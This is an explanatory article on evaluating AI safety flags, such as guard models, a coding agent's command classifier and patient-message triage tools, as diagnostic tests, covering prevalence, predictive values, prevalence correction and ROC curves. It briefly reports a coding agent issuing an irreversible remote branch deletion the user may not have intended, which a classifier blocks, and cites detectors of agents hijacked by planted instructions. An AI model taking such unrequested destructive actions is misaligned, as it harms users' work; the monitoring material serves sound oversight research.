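# Evaluating an AI safety flag as a diagnostic test

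## What it means to treat a safety flag as a diagnostic test

A safety flag is an automatic warning that an AI system's output, its action or a message sent to it is hazardous. Sometimes harmless material is flagged, and sometimes a hazard is missed. Blood tests and X-ray readings make the same two kinds of error, and medical researchers have a standard way to measure them. They take a group of people, establish by the best means available who has the disease, give everyone the test, and count how often the result matches what they established. Safety flags can be evaluated the same way, using outputs or messages in place of people and treating experts' verdicts on each one as the truth.

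### Three flags and their medical counterparts

A chatbot's operator can put a guard model between the chatbot and its users. A guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually against a list of risk categories. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, describes guard models from NVIDIA and Alibaba that also accept user-defined categories. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) prints a short prompt that gives the guard model the categories and the conversation, and tells it to answer "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if unsafe, name the violated categories on the next. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes a system that sends the user the chatbot's reply if the label is "safe" and a stock refusal if it is not.

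Other flags apply to actions. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands for its user. In its "auto mode", a classifier judges the riskier commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The classifier should block this command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. The agent then receives the refusal and looks for a safer route.

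Flags also appear in medicine. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen automatic tools on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each tool had to flag the messages that pointed to a danger, such as a cardiac problem or a child's overdose, so that a clinician could look at them quickly.

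The medical terms map onto the three cases as follows.

| In medicine | Guard model | Command classifier | Patient-message flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | One reply | One action | One message |
| Disease | Content in a category the policy forbids | A dangerous action the user did not authorise | A clinical hazard |
| Positive test | The label "unsafe" | A decision to block | A flag for clinician review |
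| Reference standard | Labels supplied with a test set | Employees' denials and later labelling | Labels from three physicians who could not see the tools' answers |

A *hazard*, which corresponds to the disease in a medical test, is an item that the written policy counts as unsafe. The *reference standard* is the procedure whose verdict researchers treat as the truth when they evaluate the flag. It usually involves several reviewers and a rule for settling their disagreements.

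The analogy with medical testing is loose in one respect, because a hazard, unlike tuberculosis, exists only relative to a policy. Users of auto mode can list the servers and code repositories they trust, so the same upload may be a leak at one company and routine at another. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) put seven safety benchmarks into a common format but kept each benchmark's own labels, because the labels reflect different definitions of unsafe content. A report of a flag's sensitivity therefore needs to state the policy, much as a report of a medical test's sensitivity needs to name the disease.

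### Fixing the unit

Before counting anything, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one item, such as a message, a conversation, a user or an action. The choice changes every number calculated from the count. In some of the seven benchmarks in *Safety-Flag*, the item to be judged is a prompt. In others, it is a prompt together with its response, a described action, or a statement about a group of people.

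The share of hazards depends on the unit counted, such as people or messages. The news site heise, in *ChatGPT*, reported OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of a condition such as psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages contain such signs. The two figures differ by a factor of seven, presumably because most messages from a person in distress are ordinary.

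Error rates move too. Anthropic puts auto mode's false-alarm rate at 0.4% of benign actions. Suppose a working session contains 100 benign actions and the errors fall independently. The chance of at least one false alarm in the session is then 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. Real errors probably cluster in certain sessions, which would bring the figure down, but a rate that looks negligible per action can still be noticeable per session. (Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* mentions a customer's team that found a denial in roughly 10% of its sessions. That count includes correct denials, so it is not a false-alarm rate.)

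The same arithmetic raises the flag's measured sensitivity to hazards. Suppose a conversation has five hazardous messages and the flag catches each with probability one half. If one catch is enough to flag the conversation, and the errors are again independent, the flag catches the conversation about 97% of the time. A developer who evaluates the same software by conversation instead of by message can therefore report a much higher sensitivity, along with a worse false-alarm rate.

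A single message is sometimes the wrong unit for evaluating a hazard. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages, so a message-by-message evaluation can miss the risk because no single message need count as a hazard. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash, used the whole conversation as its unit when looking for talk of suicide and self-harm.

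The software can also read more than it judges. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle*, the guard model is given the conversation but instructed to judge only the last message. Auto mode resolves a similar ambiguity with a rule that treats a chain of commands as one action. Without such a rule, two evaluators could get different totals from the same log.

Finally, an evaluator has to decide which items to count. Auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. Counting those as correct passes would lower the reported false-alarm rate without any improvement in the classifier. Basu and colleagues excluded messages that were only about scheduling, billing or prescription refills, so their results describe clinical messages, not the whole inbox.

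### The two-by-two table

Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are hazards. Its flag catches 90% of the hazards and leaves 95% of the benign outputs unflagged. Every output falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is a hazard and whether it was flagged.

| | Hazard | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 hits | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 misses | 9,405 correct passes | 9,415 |
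| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Krupinski, 2017) uses the standard medical names for these cells: true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Five measures can be calculated directly from their counts.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of hazards that the flag catches | 90 / 100 | 90% |
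| Specificity | Share of benign items that it leaves alone | 9,405 / 9,900 | 95% |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (precision) | Share of flagged items that are hazards | 90 / 585 | 15.4% |
| Negative predictive value, NPV | Share of unflagged items that are benign | 9,405 / 9,415 | 99.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all items with the right verdict | 9,495 / 10,000 | 94.95% |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the two-by-two table. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that the flag catches, and specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged. A reviewer who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be real, which is a predictive value, calculated along the rows. In this example that probability is less than one in six, even though the flag catches nine in ten hazards, because the *prevalence*, the share of all items that are hazards, is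 only 1%.

Both predictive values are easier to interpret alongside the 1% base rate of hazards. The PPV of 15.4% is about 15 times that rate, so a reviewer who reads only flagged outputs finds hazards far faster than one who reads outputs at random. The NPV of 99.9% is less impressive than it looks, because 99% of all outputs are benign. About one in 940 unflagged outputs is a hazard, compared with one in 100 outputs overall.

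The "false positive rate" is the share of benign items that get flagged, or one minus the specificity, and Anthropic uses the term in this sense. In the running example it is 5%. It is often confused with the share of flags that are false, which for the same flag is 495 out of 585, or 85%.

Accuracy is the least useful of the five measures. It is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of hazardous and benign outputs: 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 95% = 94.95%. When hazards are rare, sensitivity barely affects accuracy. A flag that never fires would classify all 9,900 benign outputs correctly and miss all 100 hazards, yet its accuracy would be 99%, about four percentage points higher than the working flag's.

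This happens with real data. Of the 2,000 patient messages, the physicians judged 1,835 benign, so never flagging would have been 91.75% accurate. Basu and colleagues report counts that put all thirteen of their tools below that accuracy. The most accurate tool, at 91.65%, found only four of the 165 hazards. A simple statistical model found 160 but was 16.5% accurate because it flagged nearly every message.

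An accuracy figure is meaningful only when compared with the score of a trivial rule on the same items. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy for six language models on 50 written cases. Half of the cases called for immediate emergency care, so a rule of always sending the patient to the emergency department would have scored 50%, and the models' 89% reflects real skill. On the Medicaid messages, an accuracy of 89% would have been lower than the score from never flagging any message.

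### A verdict or a score

Some flagging systems return only a yes or no. Others give each item a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also raises more false alarms. The sensitivity and specificity at one threshold, such as the 90% and 95% in the running example, are together called an *operating point*.

Changing only the threshold can make the same system perform very differently. Basu and colleagues tested a single controller, trained to weigh missed hazards against false alarms, at two settings. At the first, it found 154 of the 165 hazards and raised 1,674 false alarms. At the second, it found four hazards and raised six false alarms. The study labels the second setting "sensitivity-optimized", even though it missed nearly all the hazards. The underlying scores separated hazards from benign messages equally poorly in both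 settings.

A flag that gives only a verdict, without a score, has no threshold to adjust, so it can be measured at only one operating point. This limits tests of commercial language models in practice. Hu had to leave cells blank for a model whose provider hides the probabilities behind its answers, and the Medicaid study could not draw a full curve for any of the large language models it tested. Asking the model for several verdicts on the same case partly solves this problem. In *Beyond Simulations*, a language model judged each conversation four times, and the number of positive verdicts served as a coarse score, with the operating threshold set at three.

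A flag with a score raises three separate questions, and Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, treat them as separate domains of performance:

- *Discrimination*: does the score rank hazards above benign items? The usual summary is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds.
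- *Classification*: what happens at the threshold actually in use? The two-by-two table answers this one.
- *Calibration*: can the stated probability be believed, so that about 30% of the items scored 0.3 turn out to be hazards?

A good result on one measure of performance does not guarantee a good result on another. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change how it ranks patients, so its discrimination would stay the same. But the probabilities would be far too low, and no patient would reach the usual 10% threshold for recommending advanced surgery. A safety score could fail in the same way if a software update rescaled its output, and a test of ranking alone would not detect the failure.

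They also warn against deciding whether to use a flag from any of these statistics alone. That decision depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which differs widely among the cases above. A false alarm in auto mode usually makes the agent retry once, while in the patient inbox it takes up a clinician's time.

### Where the measures come from

*On the Origin of Sensitivity and Specificity* (Binney, 2021) traces the two ideas to blood tests for syphilis in the early 1900s. They are usually credited to Jacob Yerushalmy, a biostatistician who worked on tuberculosis control in the United States. In *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947), he gave them their current definitions. Sensitivity is the probability of a correct diagnosis among positive cases, and specificity is the probability of a correct diagnosis among negative cases. He immediately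 had difficulty applying them.

The data were chest X-rays of about 1,200 people at a veterans' institution, each of whom was X-rayed with four techniques. Five experts read the films independently. Yerushalmy needed to know who was positive to determine which technique was most sensitive, but the only way to find out was to use one of the techniques being tested, which the paper calls "a vicious circle". The experts also disagreed, with one finding 50 positives and another 100 on the same 1,256 large films. One partial remedy was to count as positive the 61 people whom at least three of the five experts had marked positive on the large film. Even then, "positive" meant only that the X-ray suggested tuberculosis, not that the person had the disease.

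The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve gets its name from radar. Researchers developed it in the early 1950s to evaluate operators watching for enemy aircraft and missiles. They drew on signal detection theory, which Acoustics Today (2021) credits to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. Lee Lusted brought the curve into medicine in the 1960s, a step Krupinski connects to the unexpectedly large disagreements between readers in the postwar tuberculosis studies. The curve suits that problem well because two readers who find 50 and 100 positives in the same films may be equally good at telling a diseased lung from a healthy one, and differ only in how faint a shadow they are willing to report.

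## How prevalence changes what a flag means

The PPV of 15.4% in the running example depends on how common hazards are in the traffic, as well as on the flag itself. If the same flag, with its 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, were used on a service where a fifth of all outputs are hazards, most of its warnings would be correct. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change by converting the probability of a flag given a hazard, which evaluators measure, into the probability of a hazard given a flag, which reviewers need.

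### From sensitivity to predictive value

Write *p* for the prevalence. There are two routes to a flag. The item may be a hazard that the flag catches, which has probability sensitivity × *p*, or it may be benign and set off a false alarm, which has probability (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). The PPV is the first route's share of the total:

PPV = sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

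The same reasoning for unflagged items gives the other predictive value:

NPV = specificity × (1 − *p*) / [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

Applied to a million outputs at three prevalences, the running flag performs as follows.

| Prevalence | Hazards caught | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% | 99.89% |
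| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% | 99.999% |

False alarms hardly change from the top row to the bottom because most outputs are benign in every row, but hits fall by a factor of 2,000.

Psychologists encountered this problem in personality testing. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen had also noticed colleagues mistaking a sign's sensitivity for its predictive accuracy.

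A balanced test set can hide the mistake of confusing sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV). *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an imaginary detector of AI-written essays with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If half of the essays are AI-written, its PPV is also 95%, so a teacher who confuses the two still gets the right number. The PPV falls to about 16% if 1% of the essays are AI-written.

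### The same rule in odds

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of a benign item. A prevalence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the *positive likelihood ratio*, written LR+, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by the *negative likelihood ratio*, LR−:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

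At 1% prevalence, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, which is a probability of 18/117, or 15.4% again. The likelihood ratio carries everything the flag contributes to the PPV, and the starting odds carry everything the traffic contributes. (If a second check makes independent errors, its likelihood ratio multiplies the odds again.)

A PPV of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 after a flag, so at 1% prevalence the LR+ must be 99. With sensitivity still at 90%, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.90/99, or 0.91%, which means a specificity of about 99.1%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the required specificity is 99.991%. Raising sensitivity helps much less than reducing false alarms. If the flag in the running example caught every hazard, its PPV at 1% prevalence would rise only from 15.4% to 16.8%, whereas halving its false alarms would raise it to 26.7%.

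Prevalence is even lower in computer security. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2012) repeat the article's assumptions of a million audit records a day, one or two intrusions a day, and ten records per intrusion. With two intrusions, 20 of the million records come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000 for half of its alarms to be real. The flag in the running example would catch 18 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms a day, and the slides assume there is only one security officer.

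### Why a high NPV says little

The running flag's high NPV at 1% prevalence was mostly due to the rarity of hazards, and this effect is stronger at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. At that prevalence, never flagging anything would give an NPV of 99.99%, and the running flag's NPV is 99.999%. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, the flag would miss 50 of the 100 hazards in a million outputs instead of 10, but its NPV would fall only to 99.995%.

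The negative likelihood ratio (LR−) shows the difference better. When hazards are rare, it is approximately the hazard rate among unflagged items divided by the overall hazard rate. It is 0.105 for the flag with 90% sensitivity and 0.53 for the flag with 50% sensitivity, so the absence of the weaker flag only about halves the risk.

### Measured cases

The RARE25 imaging challenge shows the effect on real data. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) describes how eleven teams built software to find early neoplasia, meaning cancer or the abnormal growth that precedes it, in images of the gullet. All the patients had Barrett's oesophagus, which slightly raises the risk of cancer. The hidden test set held 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it, a prevalence of about 12%. Neoplasia is much rarer in routine check-ups, so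 the organisers also drew 1,000 resampled sets that kept every image without neoplasia but only one image with it for every hundred without. The main measure was the PPV at the threshold that catches 90% of the neoplasia images.

On the full set, the winning entry had a PPV of 32.0% and an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.920, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. At the 100:1 ratio, its median PPV was 3.5%, and no team reached 4%. In the odds form, the first PPV implies an LR+ of about 3.4 and the second about 3.6, so the software performed nearly the same in both cases. In each, it flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless images. That would be a heavy burden in a clinic, but it looks tolerable on the full test set because one image in eight shows disease.

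Safety flags show the same pattern. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested software that detects when an AI agent has been taken over by instructions planted in something it reads, such as an email or web page. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its PPV would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. They also audited eleven earlier evaluations. In test sets that included normal samples as well as attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

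*HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that check whether the references in a scientific paper are genuine. When 2% of references are bad, flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 have a PPV of 4.0%. Their LR+ is about 2, so a flag only doubles the odds that a reference is bad. Two DeepSeek models detect at least 89% of the bad references, but they also flag so many good ones that their PPV is below 3%. *HALLMARK* notes, as partial reassurance, that changing the prevalence does not change which tool is best. This follows from the odds form, because the tool with the larger LR+ has the higher PPV at every prevalence if the tools' error rates stay the same.

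### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) indicates how rare such hazards can be in a consumer product. Besides the figures for psychosis and mania, it gives estimates for suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The last column below shows the result of applying the flag from the running example to the share of messages.

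| Possible sign of | Users in a week | Messages | PPV of the running flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| Suicidal thinking or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

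In a footnote, OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if one person in 10,000 is ill. At that prevalence, a test that caught every case and had 99.9% specificity would flag about ten healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall.

OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably. Its post gives no sensitivity or specificity for the system behind them, so readers cannot judge how far off they might be. If OpenAI had simply counted flagged messages, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would have produced the whole psychosis figure even if there were no real cases.

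### Working back from flags to prevalence

The share of items flagged is an obvious estimate of how common a hazard is, but Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that it is a bad one and gave a correction. The share flagged is the sum of the two routes to a flag:

share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

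*p* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The flag in the running example marks 585 of 10,000 outputs, or 5.85%. The numerator is 0.0585 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.0085 and the denominator is 0.85, which gives the true prevalence of 1%. The raw share is almost six times as high. The numerator subtracts the 5% of outputs that the flag would mark if there were no hazards, and the denominator adjusts for the flag's imperfect ability to separate hazards from benign outputs. If the denominator is zero, the flag is no better than chance, and the share flagged is the same at every prevalence, so it cannot be used to estimate prevalence.

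The correction is very sensitive to errors in specificity when the share flagged is close to the false-alarm rate, as it is here. If an evaluator puts the specificity at 96% instead of 95%, the estimated prevalence more than doubles, to 2.2%. At 94%, it is slightly negative. Measuring specificity on 1,000 benign outputs leaves a margin of error of about ±1.6 percentage points on an estimated prevalence of 1%. Narrowing that to ±0.2 points would take about 60,000 benign outputs.

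### Correcting the rates that LLM judges report

Researchers have recently applied the formula to *LLM judges*, large language models that grade or label text in place of people. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a set of human-labelled examples, apply the correction, and carry the uncertainty from both steps into a confidence interval. They also show that when the judge marks few items positive, most of the human labels should go to items that are in fact negative. For the flag in our running example, their approximation gives about eleven benign examples for every hazard.

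Correction is not always the best use of those labels. Lee and colleagues compare it with the simpler plan of having people label a random sample and counting. Counting had the lower variance for all seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, but correction did better on an easier benchmark. By their formula, correcting the running flag at 1% prevalence gives nearly seven times the variance of counting with the same number of labels. When a hazard is rare, correction has the lower variance only if the false-alarm rate is below the prevalence. Another advantage of correction is that an evaluator can measure the error rates once and apply them to later batches, as long as the rates stay the same.

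In practice the corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to label 2,977 UK police incident logs. The model marked 12.8% of them as showing evidence of substance misuse. After human reviewers checked a sample, a simulation based on their findings lowered the estimate to 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%).

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge classified pairs of comments from two reviewers of a scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. Against human labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false-alarm rate is about 3.2%. If the judge marks a smaller share of pairs than that as similar, the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero. After correction, a raw rate of 5% becomes about 2%. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm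 rate from about 1% to 9%, so a raw rate of 5% might consist entirely of false alarms. The researchers allow for this uncertainty by redrawing the judge's error rates in each of 10,000 simulated samples. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, takes a similar approach to its judge's errors.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses an LLM judge to estimate, every day, the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. If the true share is 0.1% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about half of the judge's positives are false and the measured share is 90% higher than the true one. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure. It corrects for the judge's errors when the false-alarm rate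 exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect.

Low sensitivity causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitors AI agents handling customers' transactions and recognises only about a fifth of the problem patterns. If such a judge raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about five times the reported one. If it reported no problems, multiplying by five would still give zero, and without human labels the report would set no limit on the true rate. The paper presents the factor of five only as a rough illustration, because it measured sensitivity per type of problem while the judge reports problems per turn of conversation.

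### When sensitivity and specificity do not stay fixed

Every calculation so far changes the prevalence but keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed. This is valid if the hazards and the benign items in the new setting are each like those in the old one, and only their proportions differ. Formally, Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's verdict, given an item's true label, has the same distribution in both settings. Under that assumption, their estimate stays unbiased even if the labelled examples contain a far higher proportion of hazards than the traffic does.

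The benign items alone can break the assumption by changing the false-alarm rate. Some of the harmless sessions in the data that Abbasi and colleagues used are "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. Changing only their share, with attacks held at 2% of sessions, moved the detector's PPV between 3.9% and 11.7%. By the odds form, that is roughly a threefold change in the false-alarm rate, with the same detector and threshold. A different mix of hazards can likewise change sensitivity. A new mix of references could also affect one tool more than another and reverse their order, which makes the result in *HALLMARK* less reassuring.

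Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a case where the correction increased the error. LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong, so a model's accuracy takes the place of prevalence. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those marks with a single set of error rates for both models increased Gemma's estimated deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49.

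The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. The correction divides by the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confidently wrong conclusion, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each model before trusting any corrected comparison. Comparing two chatbots by their safety flags can go wrong in the same way if the error rates were measured on only one chatbot's outputs.

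One remedy is to measure error rates on the kind of content where the flag will be used. Dobi and colleagues draw their human-checked examples by the same random procedure as the daily sample, because a conveniently assembled set can misstate the error rates for the content people see. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate separate error rates for different kinds of web page, which matters because one detector's sensitivity on non-English text was only 15.1%. They measured false alarms by running the detectors on pages collected before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was AI-written and nearly every flag had to be false. After allowing for error rates that vary by language, type of site and length of text, and for drift since those pages were collected, they estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited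 text in August 2026.

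## The ROC curve, its area and the choice of a threshold

The ROC curve shows a scoring system's operating point at every possible threshold, so an evaluator can judge the scores before anyone chooses a threshold.

### Building the curve from nine items

Suppose a system scores nine outputs. Experts judge four of them to be hazards, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The five benign outputs have scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The system flags nothing when the threshold is above 0.9. The evaluator then lowers the threshold past one score at a time. Each of the four hazards passed adds 1/4 to sensitivity, and each of the five benign outputs passed adds 1/5 to the false-alarm rate.

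| Threshold | Newly flagged | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | Hazard | 25% | 0% |
| 0.8 | Hazard | 50% | 0% |
| 0.7 | Benign | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 | Hazard | 75% | 20% |
| 0.5 | Benign | 75% | 40% |
| 0.4 | Benign | 75% | 60% |
| 0.3 | Hazard | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 | Benign | 100% | 80% |
| 0.1 | Benign | 100% | 100% |

With the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis, these points form a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect system's curve would climb straight to the top left corner before moving right. Random scores would give a curve close to the diagonal, where sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate.

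### What the area measures

Each benign output adds one column to the area under the staircase. The column is one fifth wide, and its height is the share of hazards that score higher than that output. Two of the four hazards score higher than the benign output at 0.7, so its column is 0.5 high. The columns for 0.5 and 0.4 are 0.75 high, and those for 0.2 and 0.1 are 1 high. The average height, which is also the area, is 0.80.

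Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair a hazard with a benign output. The hazards at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five benign outputs, the hazard at 0.6 outscores four, and the hazard at 0.3 outscores two, so the hazard scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, or 0.8. The two methods agree because each column's height is the share of hazards that outscore one benign output, and averaging the heights gives the share for all pairs. The AUROC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen hazard outscores a randomly chosen benign output, with a tie counting as half. It is not the share of outputs that the system classifies correctly, which depends on a threshold.

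*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this interpretation to radiologists. It also showed that the area equals the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. In the paper's example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines gave an area of 0.893, while fitting a smooth curve to the same ratings gave 0.911. Straight lines tend to underestimate the area when a scale has few categories and so produces many ties. A language model that rates danger from 1 to 5 would have the same problem.

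### How precisely a test set measures the area

Hanley and McNeil also gave a formula for the standard error of the area. Write *A* for the area, *h* for the number of hazards and *b* for the number of benign items:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*h* − 1)(Q₁ − *A*²) + (*b* − 1)(Q₂ − *A*²)] / (*hb*)

Q₁ is the probability that two random hazards both score higher than one random benign item, and Q₂ is the probability that one random hazard scores higher than two random benign items. An evaluator can estimate both from the data or, when planning a study, use the approximations Q₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and Q₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

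For the nine outputs, the approximations give a standard error of 0.16. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from 0.48 to 1.12. It includes 0.5, so we cannot rule out from these nine outputs that the system does no better than chance. It also extends past 1, the largest possible area. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval when the area is close to 1 and the sample is small.

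When hazards are rare, their number limits how precisely the area can be estimated. With an area of 0.90, 100 hazards and 100 benign items give a standard error of 0.023. Adding 9,800 benign items lowers it only to 0.021, whereas adding 100 hazards instead lowers it to 0.017. A test set of 10,000 outputs with 100 hazards therefore gives an estimate only slightly more precise than a set of 200 outputs with the same number of hazards.

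In *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988) developed a method for estimating the standard error of the area without assuming a shape for the score distributions. For each hazard, the method calculates the share of benign outputs that it outscores, which is 100%, 100%, 80% and 40% for the four hazards here. For each benign output, it calculates the share of hazards that outscore it. The spread of these two sets of shares gives the standard error, which is 0.17 here.

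The *bootstrap* finds the interval by repeated sampling instead of a formula. The software draws items at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the same size. It recalculates the area, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the interval from the spread of the results. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, describe a widely applicable version that draws hazards and benign items separately, so every new set has the original number of each. Their software makes 2,000 new sets by default, and they suggest 10,000 for a reliable second digit.

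Two flags tested on the same items need a paired comparison. An unusually difficult set of hazards lowers both areas, so much of the chance variation cancels when one area is subtracted from the other. Suppose the areas differ by 0.03 and each has a standard error of 0.02. If the flags had separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be 0.028, and chance could easily explain the gap. If they share a test set and the two area estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.013, and the gap is more than twice that. DeLong and colleagues' method estimates the correlation from the data. The bootstrap accounts for it by keeping each item's two scores together when resampling.

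Without this pairing, detecting a small difference in area requires large test sets. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between areas of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 hazards and 176 benign items for each system.

### What the area leaves out

The area does not depend on prevalence, because the evaluator calculates sensitivity among hazards alone and the false-alarm rate among benign items alone. Robin and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes curves from different data sets easier to compare. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* considers it a flaw because the area therefore gives no information about PPV and NPV. Both points are fair, since a developer comparing two systems may want a number that does not depend on prevalence, while a reviewer reading the flags needs to account for how common hazards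 are in the traffic.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the flag's verdicts and the true labels. For the flag in the running example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it is 0.36 at 1% prevalence and 0.82 at 20%. Like the PPV, it depends on both the flag's quality and the composition of the traffic, but it is harder to interpret.

Calibration has no effect on the area either, as the example of the ovarian tumour model with rescaled probabilities showed.

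The area also doesn't show how well a system performs at low false-alarm rates, which is a more serious omission for safety flags. Suppose a rival system ranks one benign output first, then all four hazards, then the other four benign outputs. Like the original system, it ranks the hazard above the benign output in 16 of 20 pairs, so its area is also 0.80. If the operator can accept no false alarms, the original system catches half of the hazards and the rival catches none. If the operator can accept one false alarm, the original catches three hazards and the rival catches all four. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on numerical methods, gives the same warning about systems with equal areas when the operator needs a very high specificity.

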